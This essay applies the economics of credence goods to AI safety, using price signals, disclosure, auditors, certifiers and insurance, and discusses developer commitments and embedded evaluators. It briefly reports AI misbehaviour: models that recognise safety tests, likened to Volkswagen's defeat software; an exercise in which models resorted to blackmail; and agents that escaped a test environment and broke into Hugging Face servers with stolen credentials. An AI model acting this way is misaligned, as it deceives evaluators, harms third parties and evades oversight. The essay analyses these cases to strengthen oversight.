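When the hidden quality is safety, a low price may be the better signal. In *Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1995), a monopolist develops a product, learns how likely it is to injure someone, and sets a price from which buyers try to infer the risk. A safer product costs more to make, but an unsafe one costs the firm more in compensation, and the direction of the signal depends on which difference is larger. If the firm pays little compensation, the safe product costs more to supply overall, and a high price signals safety. If it pays a lot, the safe product costs less to supply, and a low price signals safety, because a firm with a dangerous product couldn't afford to sell so many units when each might bring a claim.

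In the running example, suppose the safe version's extra 10 of value consists of avoided accidents, and the firm has to bear some share of that loss on the basic version. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for the basic version, so a firm that sells it openly earns 5 in every row:

| Share of the loss the firm bears | Full cost of a basic unit | Price that shows the product is safe | Safe firm's profit per buyer in the market |
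|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 25, with a third of buyers buying | 3.67 |
| 20% | 12 | 25, with 38% buying | 4.23 |
| 40% | 14 | None | – |
| 70% | 17 | Just under 22, with everybody buying | 8 |
| 100% | 20 | Just under 25, with everybody buying | 11 |

At a 40% share, both versions cost the firm 14, so no price can signal which version is safe. Above that share, the safe firm earns more than the basic one, so firms have a reason to develop safe products and the paradox disappears.

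In the working-paper version, Daughety and Reinganum (1992) also ask how long a firm keeps looking for a safer design. On average, it settles for less safety than it would if buyers could observe how safe the product is. When its liability is low, it may even reject a design for being too safe. In their example, a firm drops a very safe drug made from a rare plant for a cheaper and somewhat riskier synthetic version. When liability is high, the firm would welcome a minimum safety standard, because the riskiest product it might sell is the reason it must cut the price of every safer one further to distinguish it.

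They assume that injured customers bring claims and that the firm can always pay. If either assumption fails, an AI developer belongs in the top rows of the table, whatever the law provides.

### Price together with an imperfect test

Price signalling is weakest when sellers of the basic version compete with one another. The monopolist above could earn 5 by honestly selling a basic product, but a competing firm earns nothing at a price of 10, so it gains from any sale at a higher price. The only price that deters imitation is then one at which nobody buys.

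Mahenc and Volle (2021), in *Price Signaling and Quality Monitoring in Markets for Credence Goods*, model a product whose environmental quality is hidden and an independent auditor who learns a firm's true type with probability α and publishes the result. Suppose the better quality costs 1 more to supply and buyers value it at anything from 0 to 3. Because the audit may expose a low-quality firm posing as a good one, a good firm can deter imitation by charging 3(1 − α), and a share α of buyers still buy. If α is 10%, the price is 2.70 and a tenth of buyers buy. If α is one third, the price falls to 2, which is what a firm would charge if everyone could see the quality.

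If half the firms are good, the mechanism works for accuracies from about 8% to 40%. Above that, a good firm does better by setting a different price and relying on the auditor to identify it. With fewer good firms, the mechanism works at other accuracies too. In the experiment by Bricken and colleagues, single AI-run investigations succeeded 13% of the time, which would fall inside the range if buyers could treat an auditor's chance of finding a planted aim as the accuracy α. That assumption is generous, since nobody knows the rate for aims that arise by accident.

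Volkswagen, one of Mahenc and Volle's two examples of fraud, had enough market power to signal through price and sold "clean diesel" cars with software that detected emissions tests. In ordinary driving the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as in the tests. Their price gave buyers no warning. A study commissioned by an independent non-profit, which compared European and American car models, exposed the fraud. An AI model that recognises safety tests poses the same problem, except that its developer may not have intended it.

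### Advertising when buyers never learn

Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that even advertisements with no facts in them can be informative, because only good products win repeat customers. Suppose the basic version is on sale everywhere at 10, so buyers will pay up to 20 for the safe one, and they try a new firm only if its advertising persuades them. At r = 0.1, a customer who stays is worth 66 to a safe firm, counting today's sale. If buyers learn the quality by using the product, a basic firm earns 10 from each customer once and then loses them. A campaign that costs 30 per customer is profitable only for the safe firm, so it signals safety.

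If buyers never learn, a basic firm loses customers only when somebody exposes it, which happens with probability φ in each period. A customer is then worth 11/(0.1 + φ) to the firm. At φ = 1% a customer is worth 100, so the basic firm would pay more for the campaign than the safe firm. A customer is worth the same to both firms when φ is 0.067, which is also the threshold at which reputation begins to sustain the safe version. Advertising is therefore informative only where reputation already sustains the safe version.

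The condition is also limited because it only sorts firms whose quality is fixed. A firm that can choose its quality in secret may run the campaign or set the high price and then supply the basic version. The money is already spent by then, and cheating still saves 4 a unit. For example, a developer that hosts its own model can switch off a monitor the day after a launch without customers noticing. Rasmusen and Perri report that Klein and Leffler saw a role for conspicuous spending when buyers don't know a firm's costs, since it may show them that the firm's premium is large enough to keep it honest, though it is still the premium, not the spending, that deters cheating.

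One fixed trait that does affect a firm's hidden choices is how much it cares about the people it might harm. A firm willing to give up 4 a unit to avoid harming people supplies the safe version even if φ is zero. An action that reveals this concern is useful evidence of how the firm will behave later, as long as the concern lasts.

### What developers have given up

The clearest recent case of a costly safety commitment is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude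 Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a three-day deadline on 24 February 2026 to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days and restricted defence contractors' use of it on Pentagon work. In August a judge in San Francisco found one of the two legal designations unlawful, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

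A careless firm would have lost the same revenue by refusing, so the difference lies in what a firm gets in return. Let K be the expected cost of refusing, G the goodwill the firm wins with staff and other customers, and v the value it puts on its principles. The firm refuses if G + v ≥ K, so outsiders who see a refusal learn only that v is at least K − G. If the expected cost was $200 million and the goodwill was worth $150 million, the refusal shows that Anthropic valued its two conditions at $50 million or more. If the goodwill was worth $250 million, a firm with no principles would have refused too. Outsiders know neither K nor G. K is also the cost Anthropic expected on 26 February, five days before the formal designation.

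The refusal is still better evidence than a statement of values, because the firm lost something by refusing. But it concerns what customers may do with Claude. A company could hold to both conditions and still sell a model that is easy to jailbreak or has a hidden goal.

The same act can also mean different things to different audiences, a problem that *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls contextuality. Civilian customers may have taken it as a sign of the developer's scruples, but the Pentagon saw an unreliable supplier. The appeals court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk.

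Opening a model to outsiders fits the signalling condition better. When OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to have Transluce's staff on site for six weeks, the direct cost was modest, mostly staff time and access. The risk that the visitors find a problem matters more, and it is greater for a developer whose models have problems. Suppose an inspection flags 75% of basic products and 10% of safe ones, and a product that passes sells for 10 more. Inviting the inspectors is then worth 9 a unit to a safe firm and 2.5 to a basic one, so an invitation that costs between those amounts per unit signals safety, because only the safe firm gains from it. If the inspectors flag only 13% of basic products, the invitation is worth 8.7 to the basic firm, which leaves only a narrow range of costs that would signal safety. An inspection also provides evidence about the models as well as the company's attitude,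 though how much depends on what the inspectors may see and publish.

Safety research is harder to interpret as a signal. In 2025 Anthropic published an exercise in which AI models in a fictional company resorted to blackmail. The exercise took researchers' time and produced unflattering headlines about Anthropic's own product. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment-science team, who said the point was to have "results that are visceral enough to land with people", in particular policymakers. That aim is defensible, but it means the exercise was designed to persuade as well as to measure. A firm also does not need a safe model to run such an exercise. The result was evidence that models of the time could misbehave, so it showed, at most, that the company was willing to disclose this.

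Delay has the longest history as a signal. *Decoding Intentions*, published in 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, discusses an early case in which Anthropic held back the first Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. A delay costs a careless firm somewhat more than a careful one, which needs part of the time for testing anyway. But a firm can easily stop delaying its releases. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays the accusation that Anthropic's leaders gave investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, and later released models that the company itself described as at the frontier.

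### The case that it is marketing

Sceptics think G is large. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats Anthropic's limits on military use as part of a long-running effort to build a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. It notes that the company moved into defence work earlier and more deeply than most of its rivals, and launched a version of Claude for national security customers in June 2025.

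Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf says Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. Khlaaf also argues that Anthropic has always concentrated on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

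The marketing reading explains why a firm might make sacrifices it didn't believe in, but it does not easily explain sacrifices that cost more than they bring in. Outsiders could test this reading more easily if they could estimate G, for instance from sales after the Pentagon dispute. The amended principle is stronger evidence because it shows that a commitment can lapse when competition makes it expensive. A buyer who chose a developer because of such a commitment has no claim against the developer if the commitment lapses.

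*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* also examines how a signal's meaning changes once people have an incentive to send it. If a published safety policy costs 1 per unit and brings in 10, every developer will publish one, and customers can't use it to tell careful developers from careless ones. A signal stays informative only if careless firms can't copy it cheaply.

### Making false claims expensive

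In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage calls a developer benign if it poses no significant danger to third parties. Outsiders should be able to trust that it won't cause a catastrophe by accident or let someone else steal the means to cause one, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it isn't planning deliberate harm. They should also be confident of noticing in good time if that changed. Brundage thought that no testing before release had come close to this standard.

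Companies cannot show all their evidence without giving away trade secrets, their users' privacy or details useful to attackers. CSET mentions similar tensions. Brundage's plan therefore begins by working out which facts outsiders need, and suggests neutral auditors who could confirm a claim without passing on the evidence behind it. Governments would track computing power so that a developer could not run a secret project alongside an exemplary one. Brundage also wants research on verification, and public trial runs modelled on an experiment in which American and Soviet scientists tested together whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear explosions.

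The most original proposal is a worldwide system of rewards for whistleblowers who report false claims, for example when a laboratory shows auditors a different model from the one it uses. In the running example, this raises φ. If 100 employees know that the firm is supplying the basic version, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in any period, φ rises by about 0.095. That alone is more than the 0.067 needed to keep the safe version on sale at r = 0.1. Unlike a price or an advertising campaign, the threat also works against a firm that cuts quality after making its promise. Brundage warns that badly designed rewards could encourage people to spread false reports, leak dangerous technology or cause the misconduct they then report. Employees also can't report a fault that nobody in the company has found.

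Most of this penalizes developers that lie and puts little burden on honest ones, as the signalling condition requires. Brundage concedes that a decisive signal may mean giving up flexibility that a company or an army wants to keep. Losing that flexibility would also hurt a careful developer, which may need to change its safety methods as it learns more. Outsiders would have to distinguish such a change from a weakening of its commitments.

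## Disclosure, audits and certification

A firm with a good product wants buyers to know it is good, and could publish its evidence. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed that under favourable conditions voluntary publication is enough to solve the problem of hidden quality, because buyers also learn something when a firm publishes nothing.

### What buyers can infer from silence

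Suppose six sellers have products worth 15, 17, 19, 21, 23 and 25 to a buyer. Each seller can prove its product's value for free or say nothing, but it can't lie. If all six stay silent, buyers pay the average, 20, so the three sellers with the best products gain by disclosing. The three still silent have products worth 17 on average, so the seller of the 19 discloses as well. The remaining two products are worth 16 on average, so the seller of the 17 discloses too. Buyers can now work out that the one silent seller has the worst product. Economists call this process unraveling.

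Disclosure stops early if proof is expensive. If proof costs 1.5, the seller of the 17 stays silent along with the seller of the 15, because it would gain only 1 by disclosing.

Unraveling requires that sellers know their own quality and can prove it cheaply, and that buyers understand the proof and notice when it is missing. These conditions nearly hold for cheating by models on everyday tasks, which a developer can measure and outsiders can measure again. The first condition fails for hidden goals and rare catastrophic behaviour, because the developer may not know whether its model has these faults.

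Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a seller with bad news can gain by staying silent when buyers can't tell whether it has bad news or no news. Suppose half of all models are safe and half are basic, and only half of the developers of each type have conclusive evidence about their own model. Developers who can prove that their model is safe publish the evidence and charge 25. The silent developers are the quarter who know that their model is basic and the half who don't know which type they have. Their models are worth 18.33 on average, so a developer that knows its model is basic can sell it for 3.33 more than it is worth.

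Even when developers can measure a property, some buyers may not understand what is disclosed about it. Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty showed in 2003 that voluntary disclosure may then fail, and that compulsory disclosure can make the market work better (cited in Zhang, Li and Bao, *AI as a Credence Good*, 2026). In the running example, suppose a monopolist sells a single version and only a share λ of buyers understand a true certificate, while the rest expect the basic version whatever the firm publishes. The certified safe version earns 11 from each buyer who understands, and the basic version earns 5 from every buyer, so the firm supplies the safe version only if λ is at least about 45%.

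Competition can also discourage disclosure, as Oliver Board showed in 2009. In the earlier example based on Shaked and Sutton's model, a firm facing a rival with quality 2 earned 0.04 if its own quality was 1.5, but only 0.01 if it was 1.8. If buyers think a firm's quality is 1.5 when it is 1.8, the firm earns more by not correcting them, because disclosure would intensify price competition.

### What a certifier has to gain

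Buyers who can't interpret the evidence may trust a certifier who can. In 1999, Alessandro Lizzeri asked what a monopoly certifier paid by sellers would choose to tell buyers. Suppose a third of sellers have a basic version worth 15, a third a middle version worth 20, and a third a safe version worth 25. Buyers assume that any product without a certificate is basic.

If the certifier publishes each product's exact quality, it can charge 10 and attract only the safe sellers, or charge 5 and attract the middle ones too. Either way it earns 3.33 per seller in the market. If it certifies every product that meets the basic standard and publishes nothing more, a certified product is worth 20 on average, and every seller will pay up to 5 so that buyers don't assume its product is the worst. The certifier then earns 5 per seller. The certificates are true but give buyers no new information. A firm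 that could choose its quality would have no reason to supply anything better than the basic version.

Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But sellers who choose their own certifier may look for the most lenient one. The best evidence that this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that these auditors tended to record emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their emissions. The researchers changed several rules at once, so the experiment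 does not show how much each one contributed.

Gujarat's regulators could check an auditor by measuring the same chimney again. An audit of an AI model is harder to check, because a superficial search for hidden goals and a thorough one can produce the same clean report. The audit is then itself a credence good, and the auditor, like the firm it examines, is tempted to do less careful work because buyers cannot see the difference.

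The formula for the quality-assuring price applies to auditors too. Suppose a thorough audit costs 500,000 and a superficial one costs 100,000, and each period there is a 5% chance that somebody exposes a superficial auditor. At r = 0.1, the auditor stays thorough only if its fee is at least 1.3 million, which is 500,000 plus twice the 400,000 it could save. But if developers choose their auditors, this premium also gives an auditor a reason to be lenient, because giving a client bad news could lose it the 800,000 it earns on that client.

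### Volkswagen's certified diesels

Volkswagen's diesel cars could pass emissions tests without any auditor being corrupt. American regulators certified them from the 2009 model year using laboratory tests that followed a published sequence of speeds. The cars' software detected a test from signs such as a steering wheel that did not move, and then switched the exhaust treatment fully on.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW on ordinary roads, in the study that later exposed the fraud. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the legal limit, while the BMW mostly met it. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold certification from its next models. By then it had sold about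 11 million cars with the software worldwide.

The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than 30 billion euros. If proper exhaust treatment would have cost an extra 300 euros per car, cheating saved about 3.3 billion. On those figures, and ignoring the delay before the company had to pay, cheating would have been profitable only if the chance of getting caught was below about 11%. Its managers may have thought the chance was that low, since the cars had passed official tests for years. They may also not have expected such a large penalty.

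The economists Rüdiger Bachmann, Gabriel Ehrlich, Ying Fan and Dimitrije Ruzic estimated that the scandal also reduced the combined American sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart by about 100,000 cars. Some Volkswagen customers presumably moved to these brands, but more buyers seem to have lost confidence in German cars. Buyers treated "German" as a label for quality, much as McQuade and colleagues' buyers judge tomatoes by their country of origin. BMW lost sales even though its car had done well on the road. The suspicion was not entirely unfair to Mercedes-Benz, whose parent company later paid to settle American claims about its own diesel emissions.

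The certificate also did not distinguish cars that beat the limit from cars that only met it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so. Buyers who could see only that a car had passed would not have paid more for a cleaner one, so the firms gave up little by agreeing. The agreement also removed the risk that a rival would show regulators what was possible.

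The main lesson for AI is that the road test succeeded because it measured the cars in ordinary use. Doing the same for an AI model means examining records that usually only the developer or its customers hold.

### Two AI developers and a certificate that few understand

Zhang and colleagues build a model of competition between two AI providers in which every certificate is true. Each provider chooses between a basic model and a reliable one. The reliable model makes fewer errors, which adds v to its value for a user, but it is slower, which subtracts ℓ. The provider pays a fixed amount F to develop it and an extra s for each user.

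A provider with the reliable model can buy certification, such as an outside audit. The more it buys, the more users understand that the model is reliable. If x is the amount of certification, the comprehension share is

λ = λ₀ + e · x,

where λ₀ is the share who would recognise the better model anyway and e is the effectiveness of certification, which costs k·x²/2. Users who understand count the full v when they choose. The others count none of it, although they benefit from it if they buy. Everybody notices the slower speed, so the average user sees an advantage of λv − ℓ. Users also differ in which provider's software suits them, and t measures how strongly this affects their choice.

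If both providers offer the basic model, each earns t/2. A provider that alone switches to the reliable model and buys the most profitable amount of certification gains from the switch only if F is below

F* = k(3t − s − ℓ + λ₀v)² / (2(9tk − e²v²)) − t/2.

The table shows this calculation for t = 1, v = 1, s = 0.3, ℓ = 0.1, e = 0.5 and k = 1.

| | λ₀ = 20% | λ₀ = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Users who understand after certification | 28% | 90% |
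| Price of the reliable model | 1.26 | 1.47 |
| Its share of the market | 48% | 58% |
| Its provider's profit before the fixed cost | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Each provider's profit if both stay basic | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Highest fixed cost at which a provider would switch alone (F*) | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| Highest fixed cost at which one reliable model raises welfare | 0.28 | 0.34 |

When only 20% of users initially understand the reliable model's value, no provider offers it, even if it costs nothing to develop. The model adds 1 unit of value and 0.4 units of running costs and lost speed, but users on average see only 0.28 of that value. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. Both providers offer only the basic model, even though one reliable provider would make the market as a whole better off at any fixed cost up to about 0.28.

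The trap shrinks as more users understand, but does not disappear. With λ₀ at 80%, both providers offer the reliable model if its fixed cost is below about 0.15, and only one does between 0.15 and 0.16. Above 0.16 neither does, although one reliable model would still raise welfare at fixed costs up to 0.34. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to limited comprehension, which explains only part of it. Even if every user understood without a certificate, a provider would switch alone only at fixed costs up to 0.22, while one reliable model would raise welfare at costs up to 0.35. A provider with a better product must share some of the gain with its customers, which weakens its incentive even when quality is visible.

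With these numbers, better certificates help less than better-informed users. When λ₀ is 20%, doubling the effectiveness of certification raises F* only from −0.05 to −0.01, while raising λ₀ to about 36% is enough to make F* positive. Liability that adds 0.3 to the cost of each basic unit raises F* to about 0.05, even if users are no better informed.

A minimum standard that bans the basic model raises welfare if v − ℓ − s exceeds 2F, which here means a fixed cost F below 0.3. At a fixed cost of 0.1, the standard adds 0.4 to welfare, while the market alone adds nothing if λ₀ is 20%. Zhang and colleagues recommend such standards for uses like medicine, where nearly everyone needs reliability, but warn against them for casual drafting, where a fast, cheap model may be the better product.

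The model leaves out several of the difficulties that make AI safety a credence quality. It assumes that providers know which AI model they have, that certificates are never wrong, and that a provider can't get its AI model certified and then secretly run a cheaper one. Users who do not understand a certificate also learn nothing from a high price, a rival's silence or what better-informed users buy. The model has only one period, so providers cannot build reputations, and all the benefits of reliability go to the user.

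Without these assumptions, reputation and learning from other buyers would help the reliable provider, while false certificates and harm to bystanders would make the trap worse. In the model, neither provider certifies when both are reliable, because neither can use certification to win customers from the other. Both stay reliable because if one switched to the basic model, its rival would immediately start to certify. But the rival might not notice the switch, because safety is hidden.

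### Grades, thresholds and how closely to check

A label can give a product's exact quality or only confirm that it passed a threshold. Sheldon and Roe's *Vertical product differentiation and credence goods* compares the two kinds of label using Shaked and Sutton's model, in which firms differ in quality to avoid a price war. It assumes that a public agency measures quality perfectly and charges firms for the label. The paper covers countries that open their markets to each other, while Sheldon and Roe's 2007 model covered a single country.

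Without labels, a single firm sells the minimum quality at the monopoly price. If incomes are spread evenly from 1 to 3, that price is 1.5 and a quarter of buyers don't buy. An exact label restores the qualities and prices of a market where buyers can observe quality, provided that the label costs less than the higher-quality firm's profit.

A pass-or-fail label works only if the agency sets the threshold close to the quality that the better firm would have chosen. If it is too low, the two products become so similar that a price war wipes out the firm's profit. If it is too high, the firm can't afford to meet it. Suppose the minimum quality is 1, and a product of quality q has a fixed cost of 0.05 + 0.1(q − 1)². In Sheldon and Roe's model, the better firm then earns

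(25/9)(1 − 1/q) − 0.05 − 0.1(q − 1)² − the price of the label.

The firm would choose a quality of about 2.8. If the label costs 1.15, any threshold between roughly 1.9 and 3.9 keeps the firm in the market, but if it costs 1.35, the range shrinks to between 2.3 and 3.3. Outside the range, the firm leaves and the market returns to the minimum quality. An expensive audit therefore leaves a regulator less room for error. An error is less likely if countries recognise each other's labels, because firms can then choose whichever threshold suits them better. For two countries, mutual recognition works better in the model than a single agreed standard that turns out to be wrong.

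Sheldon and Roe assume that every buyer understands the label, which favours exact grades. The users in Zhang and colleagues' paper would probably find a pass mark easier to use than a table of error rates. An AI regulator therefore faces a trade-off between a simple label that may be set at the wrong level and a detailed one that few customers can read. Publishing both would cost little once somebody has done the tests.

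Firms may also choose how closely an outsider checks them. Liebi (2002), in *Monitoring Eco-Labels*, studies sellers of products such as organic vegetables who pay for monitoring, and so in effect choose their own φ. Closer monitoring lets a firm credibly promise high quality at a lower price. Liebi finds that all firms selling high quality settle on the same level of monitoring, which is higher than would be best for society.

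The running example gives a similar result. Suppose monitoring that produces a detection probability of φ costs 10φ a unit. At r = 0.1, a firm can credibly sell the safe version at 14 + 10φ + 0.4/φ. Competing firms choose φ = 0.2, which gives the lowest such price, 18, and spend 2 a unit on monitoring. But the safe version would stay on sale at φ = 0.076, where monitoring costs only 0.76 and the price is 20. The lower level of monitoring would save real resources, while the higher price would only transfer money from buyers to firms.

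Liebi's conclusion depends on the assumption that monitoring serves only to catch cheats. An audit of an AI model may also find faults that the developer did not know about, and so protect people who never bought the product. Liebi's calculation leaves out both benefits, so it is a poor reason to expect too much auditing of AI. It also leaves future monitoring fees out of the profits that a firm stands to lose, so the exact level it gives is doubtful.

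### How to pay an auditor

If an auditor's diligence is hard to observe, a government can try to reward the results of the audits. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways for a government to pay private auditors whom AI developers have to hire. A bounty pays only for catching an unsafe developer. A "vigilant" payment goes to every auditor, but the government takes it back if it discovers that the auditor missed something.

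In the main example, a thorough auditor spends 1 more than a lax one and catches 60% of unsafe developers, while a lax auditor catches none. Auditors receive 1.2 for each developer they audit. Developers see how thorough their auditor is before they decide whether to be safe.

| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, lax auditor | Vigilant payment, thorough auditor | Vigilant payment, lax auditor |
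|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most because thorough auditing changes what developers do. In this example, a developer that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% chance of disaster, and an auditor that catches it slows it to half the normal speed. Against an unsafe rival and with a lax auditor, a safe developer expects to lose 1 and an unsafe one expects to earn 30. With a thorough auditor, the safe developer expects to earn 39 and the unsafe one 25, so developers choose safety. A thorough auditor on a bounty then finds nobody to catch and loses its investment, so auditors learn to be lax and developers go back to being unsafe.

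The vigilant payment rewards an auditor whose clients are safe, so it does not have this problem. But it works only if the government finds out about the faults that auditors miss, and Bova and colleagues assume that it always does. If the government finds out only with probability z, a lax auditor keeps its payment with probability 1 − z, and the payment has to be more than 1/z times the cost of being thorough to give the auditor a reason to be thorough. If z is 10%, the payment rises from just over 1 times that cost to more than 10 times. For faults that come to light once in a hundred periods, it would have to be more than 100 times.

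Under the vigilant payment, a lax auditor earns more than a thorough one if developers are always safe (top row of the table). Bova and colleagues find that auditors may then become complacent, which lets developers become unsafe again. They add that generous payments slow down developers whose products carry little risk.

The published version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), assumes 50 auditors and 50 AI companies that copy whichever of their peers do best. Reducing the auditors to about 10 made no difference, but reducing the companies to about 10 weakened the benefit of the payments. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so the effect in practice could be weaker still. No government pays auditors of frontier AI in either of these ways, so the model is untested in practice.

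### Audits and disclosure in late 2026

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including any role outside evaluators played. The law makes it easier to notice when a developer discloses nothing, but it does not require an audit, so developers can publish information that nobody has checked.

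Outside evaluators gained more access during the autumn, though less than developers had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic first pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Ten days later OpenAI set out the areas it wanted outside assessors to cover and the principles it wanted them to follow, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November the company announced the first four assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

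Transluce has published the terms of its OpenAI assessment. It takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. This removes the most direct reason for an auditor to please its client. But OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff members and decides on any request for more access. It can also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the assessment includes at least one such model. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

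The most useful term may be Transluce's right to report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for the six staff members it is sending for four months. Without such a right, outsiders who read a clean report can't tell whether the auditor looked and found nothing or never had the chance to look. If auditors always publish refusals, a developer can no longer hide bad news by quietly refusing requests, and part of Grossman and Milgrom's argument about silence applies again. The right is less useful for models that auditors are not allowed to write about at all.

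NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what the company had promised, and Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees, but points out that nobody forced OpenAI to let credible assessors in to do valuable work. The pilots are short, and Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027. The pilots will also provide evidence of how much access a developer grants when an auditor asks for more.

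### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR, whose investigation followed a dispute over how employees may deal with outsiders, published a detailed report in late August.

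Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published the details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company cited a pattern of misconduct and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

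The researchers' accounts differ from the company's, and each concerns different events. Korbak says OpenAI told him, in conversation but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company's reason was her access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had received this access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had reported the matter within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed.

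Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence that OpenAI has kept private. A company may have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information and to keep personnel files private. But the effect on disclosure does not depend entirely on who is right. Korbak et al. say that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and that employees no longer know which contacts with outside groups the company allows.

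In the earlier example of 100 employees who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a false claim in any period, the chance that at least one reports it is about 9.5%. If fear halves each employee's chance of reporting, the combined chance falls to about 4.9%, below the 6.7% needed to keep the safe version on sale at r = 0.1. Fear also makes embedded auditors less effective, because they depend on employees to tell them where to look.

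The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI did include METR among its four assessors in November. It has so far granted narrower access than Altman pledged, but nothing in the public record ties this to the dismissals.

### Insurance as evidence of safety

An insurer has a reason to find out how safe a product is, because it loses money if it is wrong. The premium it charges a developer could therefore work as a safety rating. If the basic version causes 10 more in expected accident losses per unit than the safe one, an insurer that covers all losses and can tell the versions apart will charge 10 more for the basic one. The developer would save 4 by supplying the basic version but pay 10 more for insurance, so it supplies the safe one. If the insurer publishes its premiums, buyers can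 compare those without having to understand any tests.

Limits on insurance cover weaken the signal. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million accident that costs 10 million, a policy that pays at most 1 million makes the basic version only 1 a unit more expensive to insure. The developer then saves 3 a unit by cheating, and the premiums for the two versions are similar.

The insurer also has to tell the versions apart. Suppose it adds 10 to the premium of any developer whose product fails an inspection. If the inspection flags 75% of basic products and 10% of safe ones, a developer that cheats expects to pay 6.5 more than an honest one, which is enough to deter cheating. If it flags only 13% of basic products, the difference falls to 0.3, and charging every developer the same premium would work about as well.

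Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, describes a mixed record for insurers. Some have enforced safety codes, audited their clients and paid for safety research. Others have underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Insurance also weakens a client's reason to be careful. Trout expects insurers to improve safety least for small accidents involving a firm's own customers, where the market already punishes carelessness, and most for catastrophes that harm other people.

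For those catastrophes, Trout proposes that governments require the leading developers to buy cover from a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly. The proposal would bar a developer from setting up its own insurer, because the risk would then stay with the developer. A single insurer can refuse cover without losing the client to a cheaper rival. Unlike Lizzeri's monopoly certifier, which had no reason to distinguish good products from bad, an insurer pays claims when it misjudges a risk. If the developers jointly own the insurer, each also helps pay for the others' accidents, and so has a reason to want the other developers inspected.

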